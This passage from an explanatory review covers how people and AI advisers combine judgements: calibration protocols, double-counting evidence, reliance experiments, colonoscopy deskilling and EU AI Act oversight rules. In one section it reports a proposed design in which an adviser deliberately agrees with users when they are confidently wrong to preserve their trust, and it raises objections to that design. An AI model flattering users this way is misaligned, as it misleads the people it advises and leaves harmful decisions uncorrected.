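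Calibration also takes many cases to learn. Collina and colleagues show that their algorithm needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases before the guarantee for numerical predictions applies. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is about a billion patients, or over 2,700 years for a hospital that sees 1,000 a day. This too is a worst-case figure. A model might be well calibrated much sooner, but a hospital would have to check that from its own records.

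The protocol extends to groups, with a limit of 2n/(ε²δ) rounds for n parties. Five doctors and a model would therefore need at most 12,000 statements in total. One party must be calibrated with respect to all the others, who need to be calibrated only with respect to that party. A tumour board could give the model this central role, so that its members would not have to be calibrated with respect to each other.

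### People can agree without pooling what they know

A person and a model can agree without using all the information they have between them. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, illustrate this with two random bits. Suppose, for example, that a drug works if a patient has both or neither of two gene variants, and that each variant occurs independently in half of patients. The doctor knows about one variant and the model about the other. Each puts the chance that the drug works at 50 per cent, so they agree immediately. If they had shared the two facts, they would have known whether the drug would work.

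*Collaborative Prediction* gives a condition that rules out such cases. If a rule that uses both parties' information beats a constant guess, some rule that uses only one party's information must also beat it, if only slightly. The gene example fails this condition because neither variant is informative on its own. Linear rules, which add up separate contributions from each fact, satisfy it. The two parties can then do at least as well as the best linear rule for their combined information, without revealing the facts to each other. This is reassuring if each symptom raises or lowers a risk by a fixed amount, but not if the meaning of one symptom depends on another.

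What the parties exchange matters too. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, construct a problem in which exchanging probabilities works but exchanging actions doesn't. With three facts, of which Alice has the first and third and Bob has the second, a conversation can go like this:

| | Alice | Bob | Alice again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging probabilities of success | 70% | 55% | 45% |
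| Exchanging actions | Treat | Treat | Treat |

Suppose treatment is right if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of success. When Bob says 55 per cent, Alice can infer his fact from the number, combine it with her own and conclude that they should not treat. If he says only "treat", she learns nothing, because he would have said the same whatever his fact was. In this problem, exchanging actions leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time. The limit on rounds is lower for actions, at 100 instead of 1,000, but this is less of an advantage than it seems, because the parties may agree sooner as a result of telling each other less.

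### What the protocol assumes about the person

Collina and colleagues can convert any predictive model into one that is approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to, but they can't do this to a doctor. They are right that calibration is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality, since a perfectly rational person with a correct prior would satisfy it automatically. However, Nalisnick and colleagues note that people are typically not good at stating calibrated confidence.

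If only the model is calibrated, each of its replies is still guaranteed to be at least as accurate, on average, as the number the doctor has just stated. But her next reply can undo the improvement, and the two may never agree. For example, she might say 60 per cent in every round, whatever the model replies.

A doctor who is too agreeable causes a problem that is harder to notice. Suppose the model's first predictions are calibrated and she repeats them. Of the patients for whom both predict a 30 per cent chance of return, 30 per cent return, so she is conversation-calibrated too. The conversation ends after one reply and the log shows perfect agreement, but she has contributed nothing. The same is true of the radiologist who enters "no recall" for every woman and then adopts the AI system's answer.

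Even with the theorem's guarantee of improved accuracy, the protocol could make the doctor less accurate than she would have been alone. The theorem compares the final prediction with the model's first prediction and the doctor's first reply, but she gives that reply after seeing the model's prediction, so her unaided judgement isn't part of the comparison.

*Collaborative Prediction* uses a stricter condition, called no conversation swap regret. For each pair of consecutive numbers, a party's predictions must be at least as accurate as those of the best rule in a chosen set of rules that use that party's own information. A doctor who copies the model and ignores a useful symptom would fail this condition if the set includes a rule based on that symptom. An algorithm can enforce the condition only for the model.

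A hospital might try to correct a doctor's numbers instead of her behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe how a stated probability could be distorted:

stated = 50 + c × (honest estimate − 50) + a × (previous speaker's number − 50),

with all numbers in per cent. A value of c above 1 represents overconfidence, and a positive a represents a pull towards whatever the other party has just said. Suppose c is 1 and a is 0.5. A doctor whose honest estimate is 55 per cent, and who has just heard the model say 70, will say 65. A program that has learned this pattern from past conversations can turn the 65 back into 55.

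Correcting a doctor's distorted statement works only if the distortion is stable and the statement still contains her own view. If she merely repeats the model's number, no correction can recover what she would have thought on her own. Shi and colleagues tested their method on AI agents, so we don't yet know whether human distortions are stable enough.

### Counting the same evidence twice

One common distortion is correlation neglect, in which people treat advice as independent of what they already know, although both draw on the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give figures that show how much independence matters. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70 per cent of those who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. After a single flag, the chance of disease is

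(0.001 × 0.7) / (0.001 × 0.7 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 6.5 per cent.

If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance rises to

(0.001 × 0.7²) / (0.001 × 0.7² + 0.999 × 0.01²) = 83.1 per cent.

Now suppose that the doctor and the AI system react to the same shadow on the same scan and always flag the same people. The second flag adds no information, so the chance that a flagged patient is ill is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who treats the AI system's flag as independent confirmation will put the chance at 83.1 per cent, although 93 or 94 of every 100 such patients are healthy.

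Real cases usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Amin and colleagues define overlap, r, as the share of the AI system's evidence that the person already has. They measure amounts of evidence by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate's error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI system's. A person who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

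1/T + 2rτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

Without overlap, the second term disappears and she combines the evidence perfectly. The table shows the result when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1. Lower numbers are better.

| AI system's evidence compared with the person's | Person alone | AI alone | Together, 25% overlap | Together, 50% overlap | Together, 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
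| The same amount | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Twice as much | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.38 | Not possible |

When overlap is below one half, advice always helps this person. Above one half, she does worse with it unless the AI system is strong enough, with τ_A greater than (τ₀ + τ_H)(2r − 1). At 60 per cent overlap in this example, the AI system needs more than 0.4 times as much evidence as she has for its advice to help. At 90 per cent, she does worse with advice than without it in both possible rows, even though the AI system has some evidence she lacks. A perfectly rational person would benefit from the advice in every column.

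In the bottom row, where the AI system has twice as much evidence as the person and the overlap is 50 per cent, the system helps her but would do better without her. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly the same as AI systems improve, as long as they learn from the same kinds of sources. If that is right and people keep double-counting, including the person will eventually make the result worse on every such task. They suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate new evidence from evidence the person already has.

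These results come from a model with normally distributed evidence, and Amin and colleagues say that researchers still need to measure overlap in practice. Overlap is probably high when a radiologist and an AI system read the same mammogram, but it may be much lower between a family doctor who has known a patient for years and a model trained on laboratory results.

Conversation calibration would rule out this mistake. A doctor who says 83 per cent after the AI system's flag, when only 6.5 per cent of such patients are ill, is badly calibrated, and outcome records would show it. But the disease is so rare that it might take years for her to see enough double flags to notice.

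### Why no fixed formula can replace the conversation

A person and a model could also skip the conversation and combine their calibrated opinions with a fixed formula, such as an average, but the result can be less accurate than either opinion alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this for yes/no decisions in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider every fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into an answer, and call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate party. They show that the only reliable rules always follow the same party, except when another is completely certain.

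An example with 150 patients shows what can go wrong.

| Doctor's estimate | Model's estimate | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| 70% | 40% | 30 | 0 |
| 40% | 70% | 30 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 20 | 20 |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. The doctor says 70 per cent for 100 patients, of whom 70 are ill, and 40 per cent for 50, of whom 20 are ill. The same is true of the model. If each diagnoses illness when the estimate is above 50 per cent, each is right about 100 patients. If they average their estimates, they get 55 per cent whenever they disagree, so they diagnose illness in 60 healthy people and are right about only 70 patients. Following whoever is more confident gives the same result.

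These numbers were chosen as a hard case, and averaging may work well in many real settings. The theorem shows only that calibration doesn't guarantee it will. Each party's 70 per cent is correct on average but wrong once we know what the other said, and a fixed formula can't account for this. Complete certainty is the exception because nothing the other party says can change it. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. Other methods need either independent errors or data on how often each combination of the two parties' opinions and the outcome occurs.

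Repeated exchange uses data of this kind. After each case, the algorithm receives the outcome and can compare it with both opinions. In the example, a model that keeps its estimate at 70 per cent after the doctor has said 40 violates conversation calibration, because none of those patients are ill. It could learn to respond with 0 per cent when its first estimate was 70, and with 100 per cent when it was 40. Every diagnosis in the bottom two rows would then be right, and the same method would correct the second row.

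However, conversation calibration doesn't require the model to learn this. The model could also repeat the doctor's 40 per cent for all 50 patients and remain calibrated, because 20 of them are ill. Learning from outcomes avoids the losses in the no-free-lunch theorem, but the exchange can still end in an agreement that doesn't use what one party knows.

### Tests with people and with AI agents

No one seems to have tested the whole agreement protocol with doctors or others who make such decisions for a living. The closest evidence comes from experiments on parts of it.

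*Diverging Opinions* (2012) reports an economics experiment in which participants had enough information to reach agreement but continued to disagree. They used information they received directly but discounted information they had to infer from other people's actions, probably because they were too sceptical of others' ability to decide well. This is a serious problem for agreement protocols, which rely entirely on such inferences. The experiment didn't test whether people are equally sceptical of models. If they are, a doctor would learn more from a model that points to an abnormal blood result than from one that raises its estimate from 30 to 45 per cent.

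More detail doesn't always help AI systems, though. Shi and colleagues gave pairs of language models a maze to solve, with each model seeing only half of the squares. They tested four OpenAI models, the newest from the GPT-5.4 family. For three of the four, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves. When a small program first corrected the probabilities using past results, success rates at least doubled after four rounds. With two of the models, they also tried passing on the full response, including the reasoning where available, and almost no pair solved the maze.

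Part of the gain from correction had little to do with communication. The right move was down or right 97 per cent of the time, and for one model, a crude rule that replaced predictions of "up" or "left" worked about as well as the correction. For GPT-5, the correction did slightly better than the rule.

Noorani and colleagues tested repeated exchange with people in their shape-counting experiment, although participants didn't have to reach agreement with the AI system. In one version of the experiment, participants who had missed the right number ended up with it in 35.8 per cent of trials when the system's list of possible numbers included it, and in 6.4 per cent when it didn't. So people do revise in response to a model, but these participants still failed to adopt the right number in almost two-thirds of the trials where the list included it.

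Noorani and colleagues also object to agreement as a goal, because agreement protocols treat the person and the model as equals, while in a hospital the doctor is responsible for the decision and can end the conversation at any time. Their method requires less of the doctor than conversation calibration does, but it guarantees less because it controls only the system's lists.

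## How do people change their behaviour once AI support is routine?

Working with an AI system can change a doctor's adherence level, her unaided accuracy or the way her stated numbers differ from her real opinion. The protocols described so far take such facts about people as given, and designers usually measure them once, soon after people first use the system.

Three changes are easy to confuse, because each can make a radiologist miss a tumour that the AI system has also missed. She may look less carefully because the system has already given an answer (effort crowd-out). She may have come to trust the system too much. Or she may have lost the ability to see such tumours (deskilling). If she has only stopped looking carefully, she can start again tomorrow if she has a reason to, but she can't regain a lost skill that quickly.

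The evidence also covers very different lengths of time. Most experiments on effort last about an hour. Research on how trust changes consists mainly of models and simulations. Only the studies of tennis umpires and colonoscopy cover professionals' work over months or years.

### What people add at each level of AI confidence

Agarwal and colleagues found a way to predict joint performance without explaining why people respond to advice as they do. Suppose a calibrated AI system puts the probability that a statement is true at x. They define V(x) as the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. V(x) therefore reflects the effects of everything the person does in response to x, such as trusting it, ignoring it or checking less carefully.

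Someone who always followed the system would answer "true" when x is above 50 per cent and "false" when it is below, and would be right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. If V(x) is lower than this, people are overriding right answers more often than wrong ones. They are under-using the system, because they would do better to follow it every time. A rational person would never do worse than max{x, 1 − x}, because she could always follow the system when her own evidence was weak. People who do better than this may still be using the advice badly, since a better judge might have gained more from it.

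In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no access to the internet, and could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at a larger prize, and were shown the correct answer after each statement. The table shows their accuracy at four values of x.

| AI system's probability that the statement is true (x) | Accuracy from following the system | Accuracy of people who see x, V(x) |
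|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Overall, participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time and the system 73.3 per cent. Participants did much better than the system when it was uncertain, but worse when x was below 33 or above 69 per cent.

In this experiment, the curve of V(x) was lowest in the middle and bent upwards on both sides. With a curve of this shape, giving people the exact probability is never worse than giving them a less precise one. Suppose x is 24 per cent for half of the statements and 81 per cent for the other half. People who see the exact numbers are right 76 per cent of the time overall, but those who see only the average of the two, about 52 per cent, are right about 63 per cent of the time.

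### Five policies, predicted and then tested

Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to predict the accuracy of five policies. In September 2024 they tested all five on about 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy.

| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see x | 75.1% | 74.9% |
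| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing x | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see x | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels of x | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without seeing x | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every result was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. The third row is a weaker test than the others because it repeats the policy that produced the curve.

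Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from selective automation, in which the AI system decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. This was 5.8 points more accurate than people working without the system. Showing people the system's probability for the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. This makes sense, because a probability of 45 or 60 per cent is little help in deciding a case. Full automation would have been about 1.5 points less accurate than either version of selective automation, so people were still worth including.

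A method that first asked people for their opinion and then combined it with x in the best possible way would have reached about 75.3 per cent, hardly more than selective automation. The elaborate exchanges of opinion in agreement protocols could therefore have improved the result on this task by almost nothing.

### Less effort, but mostly too much confidence

Participants put in less effort when the AI system's answer seemed certain. They spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when x was 100 per cent than when it was 50 per cent. Averaged over all statements, participants who saw x took 44.6 seconds, compared with 48.3 for those who did not. They also consulted outside sources less often, for 63 per cent of statements instead of 69 per cent.

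This did little damage, and people mostly saved effort where their input was least needed. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants would have been right using only their own evidence, and seeing x lowered this figure by only 0.1 points. The drop was larger, at 2.7 points, when the system was confident that a statement was false, but such statements were rare.

Overconfidence mattered more. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. To separate overconfidence from distrust of the AI system, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to each source of evidence. In a simple version of their model,

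log-odds of the final estimate = b × log-odds of x + c × log-odds of the person's own evidence,

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). If the two sources are independent and true and false statements are equally common, a rational person sets b and c to 1. The participants' values were 0.8 for b and 1.6 for c. Suppose a participant's own search suggests a 70 per cent chance that a statement is true, and the system says 30. The two should cancel out at 50 per cent, but with these weights the participant ends up at 66.

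Correcting the excessive weight people gave their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the system's evidence would have raised it by 0.1. Such people therefore need to learn how unreliable their own judgements are, rather than how reliable the system is.

Professionals may differ from amateur fact-checkers. In an earlier study of radiologists, Agarwal and other colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and c at 0.87, which means the radiologists gave the AI system far too little weight and judged their own evidence about right. So a radiologist and an amateur fact-checker can override the same advice equally often but need opposite kinds of training.

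### Does the curve stay the same?

Agarwal and colleagues also used their curve to estimate what would happen with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. On its own, the model classified 86.4 per cent of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. The best policy would leave 13.9 per cent of cases to people, compared with 45.5 per cent for GPT-4o, and would reach 86.7 per cent accuracy. If people decided every case after seeing the new model's probability, accuracy would be only 83.0 per cent. The model's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4 per cent, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

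No participant saw a probability from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to "80 per cent" from the new model exactly as they did to "80 per cent" from the old one. More generally, the method assumes that accuracy depends only on x, and that V(x) therefore stays the same when the policy changes.

This fails if the person and the AI system know the same things. For example, if both know the answer to every statement, but the system hides its answers and tells people only that half of the statements are true, x is 50 per cent for each statement, yet people are right every time. The same thing happened to a lesser degree in the experiment, where participants who worked without seeing x did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also slightly easier for them.

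The curve may also move over time. When participants made every decision and saw x, they were right 73.5 per cent of the time in July and 72.3 per cent in September. The September group judged more statements under several policies, so fatigue or the mixture of policies might explain the drop. Both experiments were single sessions of about an hour at most, and participants received feedback after every answer, which few jobs provide. The experiments can't show what V(50 per cent) would be for a fact-checker who had seen only doubtful statements for two years.

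An organisation that adopts selective automation also stops collecting the data it would need to notice a change. Once the AI system decides every case above 69 per cent, the organisation no longer learns how well people would do on those cases. Sending a small random sample of those cases to people, with x on display, would keep the whole curve up to date.

### Does a better adviser make people less attentive?

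In the fact-checking experiment, a more informative x always helped people overall, but results from a recruitment experiment seem to contradict this. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people may decide better with a worse AI system, because a good one makes it tempting to stop thinking.

In his model, a recruiter can either check for certain whether a candidate is good or rely on the system's signal. Checking takes effort C, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct decision, and relying on the signal takes none. She checks only if her chance of being wrong otherwise exceeds C. Suppose C is 0.2. With a system that is right 75 per cent of the time, she checks every candidate and is always right. With one that is right 85 per cent of the time, she stops checking and is right 85 per cent of the time. She is better off, since 0.85 is more than 1 − 0.2, but her employer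 gets worse decisions. The size of this effect depends on the assumption that checking always reveals the truth.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from a survey that had measured the applicants' mathematical skills. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with a system that was nearly perfect, 85 per cent accurate or 75 per cent accurate, and told those with a system how accurate it was. Recruiters received feedback on 12 practice applications, but not on the 32 that followed. The table shows approximate results, calculated from the published estimates.

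| AI system | Followed its advice | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Nearly perfect | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent system spent much less time than those with the 75 per cent system, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. This is better described as the weaker system slowing people down than as the better one making them inattentive. Recruiters with the weaker system may have spent the extra time wondering whether to believe it, since they did not clearly open more sections of each application.

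The difference in correct decisions between the two imperfect systems could easily be chance (p = 0.52). A difference in favour of the weaker system appears only on a ten-point scale that also accounts for recruiters' confidence, and it is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

The larger problem in these results is under-reliance. Recruiters with the 85 per cent system were about 11 points less accurate than the system alone. Even those with a nearly perfect system, who were told it was more than 99 per cent accurate, made about 15 errors in 100. An employer who wanted the most correct decisions would have done best to let the better system decide alone, and switching to a worse one would have brought no reliable gain. The work took about an hour, so the results can't show whether attention to a good system fades over months of use, which is the more worrying possibility.

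### Working faster or judging differently?

People who work faster with AI may be putting in less effort, but they may also have changed how much evidence they require. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the Swedish reading study in which half of the mammograms showed cancer, shows why these two explanations should be separated. The radiologists read the images without AI, then read them again six weeks later with an AI system's scores and markings. Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds, and sensitivity after consensus discussion fell from 81 to 75 per cent. With AI, the panel missed 39 cancers it had found in the first reading and found 16 it had missed then.

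False alarms among the 379 healthy women fell from 124 to 53. If radiologists had simply stopped paying attention, false alarms should have become more common too, or at least not much rarer. The radiologists moved towards the balance of the AI system, which on its own caught 69 per cent of cancers and cleared 96 per cent of healthy women. Individual readers changed an assessment after seeing the AI result 174 times, and 168 of those changes were from "suspicious" to "normal".

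The high share of cancers had made the radiologists unusually ready to flag a suspected cancer at the start, so the shift in judgement could be smaller in ordinary screening. They had also seen every image before they saw it with AI, so practice may explain part of the gain in speed.

Tennis offers a longer record of how people's errors change. From 2006, players at major tournaments could challenge a line call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye would show where the ball had landed. Officials made the original call without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, and had to reverse it in front of the crowd if it was wrong. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 589 matches played under this rule with 109 played without it, between 2005 and 2009. Hawk-Eye had recorded every bounce in both groups.

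Officials began to call more close balls "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from a base of about 25 per cent. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres in, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The likely reason is that a mistaken "out" call is harder to put right. The call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can lead to a second argument. When an "in" call is overturned, the point usually goes to the challenger.

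The officials don't seem to have relied on the cameras to catch their mistakes. Within 100 millimetres of the line, their first calls were wrong 1.1 percentage points less often under review, though this too could be chance. Tournaments were not randomly assigned to the new rule, and when Almog and colleagues compared only those that appeared in both groups, the shift towards "in" was in the same direction but less certain. Within matches, officials leaned further towards "in" after the cameras had overturned one of their "out" calls, which supports the researchers' explanation.

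This matters for anyone who evaluates a checking system by running it on old decisions, as researchers did with archived mammograms, because such a test assumes that people would have made the same mistakes with the system in place. In tennis, if all uncorrected errors are equally bad and reversals do no harm in themselves, the amount worth spending on review is about 32 per cent higher than that assumption implies. If a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, the assumption overstates the value of review.

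### Paying people to think for themselves

Officials who face a public reversal have a strong reason to concentrate. Most people who receive AI advice have a weaker one. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that over-reliance can be perfectly rational for the individual. Let γ be the reward for a correct decision, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of solving the case oneself. A person whose own chance of being right is P_H will accept the answer of an AI system that is right with probability P_AI whenever

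P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose the reward for a right decision and the penalty for a wrong one are together worth 10 to a person, and she values the effort of deciding for herself at 1. If she would be right 80 per cent of the time, she will accept advice from any system that is right at least 70 per cent of the time. Her choice is sensible, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to her. If the stakes were ten times higher and the effort stayed the same, the system would have to be right at least 79 per cent of the time.

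Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus paid only when the person solves the case correctly and alone. A bonus of λ / P_H, or 1.25 in this example, exactly removes the temptation to accept worse advice. They tested the idea on 180 participants who classified 30 distorted images in one session. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more for a correct answer reached alone. The third group's bonus was 6 pence but applied only to images on which the AI system had low confidence.

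The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved joint performance. When the bonus was available on every image, participants began to pursue it at the expense of accuracy. Rewarding independence on every image also rewards people for ignoring the system when it is more accurate than they are.

The scheme would have another weakness in mammography, where a radiologist could enter "no recall" for every woman without looking and still collect the bonus nearly every time. Such a scheme works only if guessing rarely gives the right answer or if someone can check that the person did the work.

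### Trust that depends on past advice

The model of partial adherence treated the adherence level as a fixed number. In practice, people learn from each piece of advice, and they may learn the wrong lesson. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, build a model on evidence that people lose trust mainly when an AI system contradicts them on cases they feel sure about. In their model, people always keep their own answer on those cases. On cases where they are unsure, they follow the system with probability

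r = 1 − the share of confident cases in which it disagrees with them.

Suppose a doctor feels sure about half of her cases and is right in 80 per cent of them. In the other half, she would be right 60 per cent of the time alone, and the system is right 90 per cent of the time. If the system never contradicts her when she is sure, she follows it in every unsure case, and her overall accuracy is 85 per cent. Now suppose the system correctly points out all her confident mistakes, so it contradicts her in 20 per cent of the cases she is sure about. If she ignores these corrections and now follows its advice in only 80 per cent of unsure cases, her overall accuracy falls to 82 per cent, although the system has become more accurate.

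The paper proposes switching between two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and the other trained to be accurate where they aren't. On a benchmark built from real people's accuracy and confidence, this raised simulated joint accuracy by up to 9 per cent compared with a single model trained for accuracy. However, nobody used the system, and the rule for trust was part of the simulation.

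There is a serious objection to building an adviser that agrees with people when they are confidently wrong. The model assumes that this agreement does not affect the decision in question. But when one AI teammate repeated the quiz experts' mistake, the experts usually rejected the right answer from the other. A doctor who learned that her adviser had been agreeing with her to keep her trust would also have good reason to stop trusting it.

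### Saying nothing to keep people listening

An AI system can avoid wearing out people's patience more honestly by staying silent when they don't need help. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, give the example of a car that warns its driver about collisions every time she parks in her own garage. She learns to ignore the warnings, even when the danger is real.

Their model gives each user a level of engagement between 0 and 1, which is the probability that she follows the next piece of advice. It changes after each decision:

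- If she receives advice but would have been right anyway, engagement falls by a share η, set at 30 per cent in the main simulation.
- If the advice saves her from a mistake, or she makes a mistake after ignoring it or without receiving any, engagement rises by 30 per cent of the distance to 1.
- If she receives no advice and gets the decision right, engagement stays the same.

If a driver starts out fully engaged, five unnecessary warnings in a row reduce her engagement to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Suppose she then meets an unfamiliar situation that she would handle correctly only 30 per cent of the time without advice. With full engagement, she would follow the advice and be right. After the five warnings, her chance of being right is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3, or about 42 per cent.

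The system can't observe engagement, so it estimates engagement from the user's successes and mistakes. It then plans several steps ahead and chooses at each step whether to give advice. Chen and colleagues had to manually set a penalty for giving advice, but here the penalty for unnecessary advice comes from the user attention it uses up. In simulations where users were always right in familiar situations, the best policy gave no advice in those situations.

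| Simulated users | Well-timed advice | Constant advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right in familiar situations | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| The same, but engagement changes slowly (η = 10%) | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Right in 80% of familiar situations | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |

Withholding advice helps only when people hardly need it. In the last row, people make enough mistakes in familiar situations that the best policy is always to advise them.

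Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested the model on people, and two of its assumptions could affect the result. The first is that the advice is always right, so people cannot engage with it too much. If the advice were sometimes wrong, a user who always followed it would need a reason to become more sceptical. The second is that people infer nothing from the system's silence. A driver whose car warns her only when something is wrong may soon read silence as "all clear" and stop looking behind her. The system would then have kept her trust in its warnings but reduced her own effort.

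### Do doctors lose skills they no longer use?

An experiment that lasts an hour can't detect a loss of skill. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen in real time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after it became routine. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these procedures before and 22.4 per cent after.

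A fall of six points is large, but the design can't show that AI caused it. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The result also doesn't distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. Doctors used to seeing a box around each growth might have searched less actively without them, and might have recovered quickly if the software had been removed permanently. The review classes the finding as a signal that needs further testing.

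The closest test so far is a Norwegian trial. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

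| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group's results differed clearly from those before its introduction. The odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times as high as before for the less experienced doctors (95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 times as high for the experienced ones (0.76 to 1.12). These ratios allow for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. The Polish decline corresponds to a ratio of 0.73, just outside both ranges. If the two measures are comparable, a loss of that size is unlikely to have occurred in Norway.

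They may not be comparable, however. The Norwegian trial counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a randomised trial in which much of the software's benefit came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors stop noticing the growths that the software is best at finding, a count of larger polyps could miss most of the loss. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they had little reason to depend on it. The 13 doctors averaged about 130 colonoscopies each with AI, far fewer than they would perform in several years of routine use.

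The result for less experienced doctors is hard to interpret. On average, their last phase took place about two years after their first colonoscopy in the trial, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve with practice. Pedersen and colleagues found no clear improvement over time, so the software may have had no lasting effect, or it may have replaced some of the learning that would otherwise have happened. A comparison group of trainees who never used the software would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

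How much a loss of unaided skill matters depends on how often doctors work unaided. In another trial that the review summarises, software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 points. If doctors gained those 9 points whenever the software was on and lost 6 points, as in Poland, whenever it was off, a hospital would find more adenomas overall if it used the software in more than about 40 per cent of procedures. If doctors gain nothing from the software, as was apparently the case for the experienced Norwegians, any loss of skill would make patients worse off however often the software was on.

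## Do laws and organisations make the same assumption?

Many laws and policies also make the compliance assumption. They allow an AI system to influence a serious decision as long as a person can overrule it, but this protects the people affected only if the overseer notices wrong advice without also rejecting right advice. A doctor whose unaided skill has declined may still be legally responsible for catching the software's mistakes.

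### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has detailed rules on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants (listed in Annex III). Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I).

The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers (the companies that develop the systems) to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Providers must also enable overseers to do the things in the left-hand column below, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column lists what else must happen for a mistake to be avoided.

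| What overseers must be able to do | What else has to happen |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions | They notice the error in the case in front of them |
| Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems | Their awareness changes their decisions, mainly when the output is wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | They compare it with evidence of their own |
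| Disregard, override or reverse the output | They do so more often when it is wrong than when it is right |
| Stop the system | They recognise the danger in time |

Article 14 mentions over-reliance, which it calls automation bias, but not under-reliance. Yet the London arbitrators rejected about three-quarters of the AI system's correct warnings about cancers that the original screening had missed. A reminder not to trust the system too much could lead people to reject even more correct warnings. If the system is usually right, people who follow it less often without getting better at telling when it is wrong will make more mistakes.

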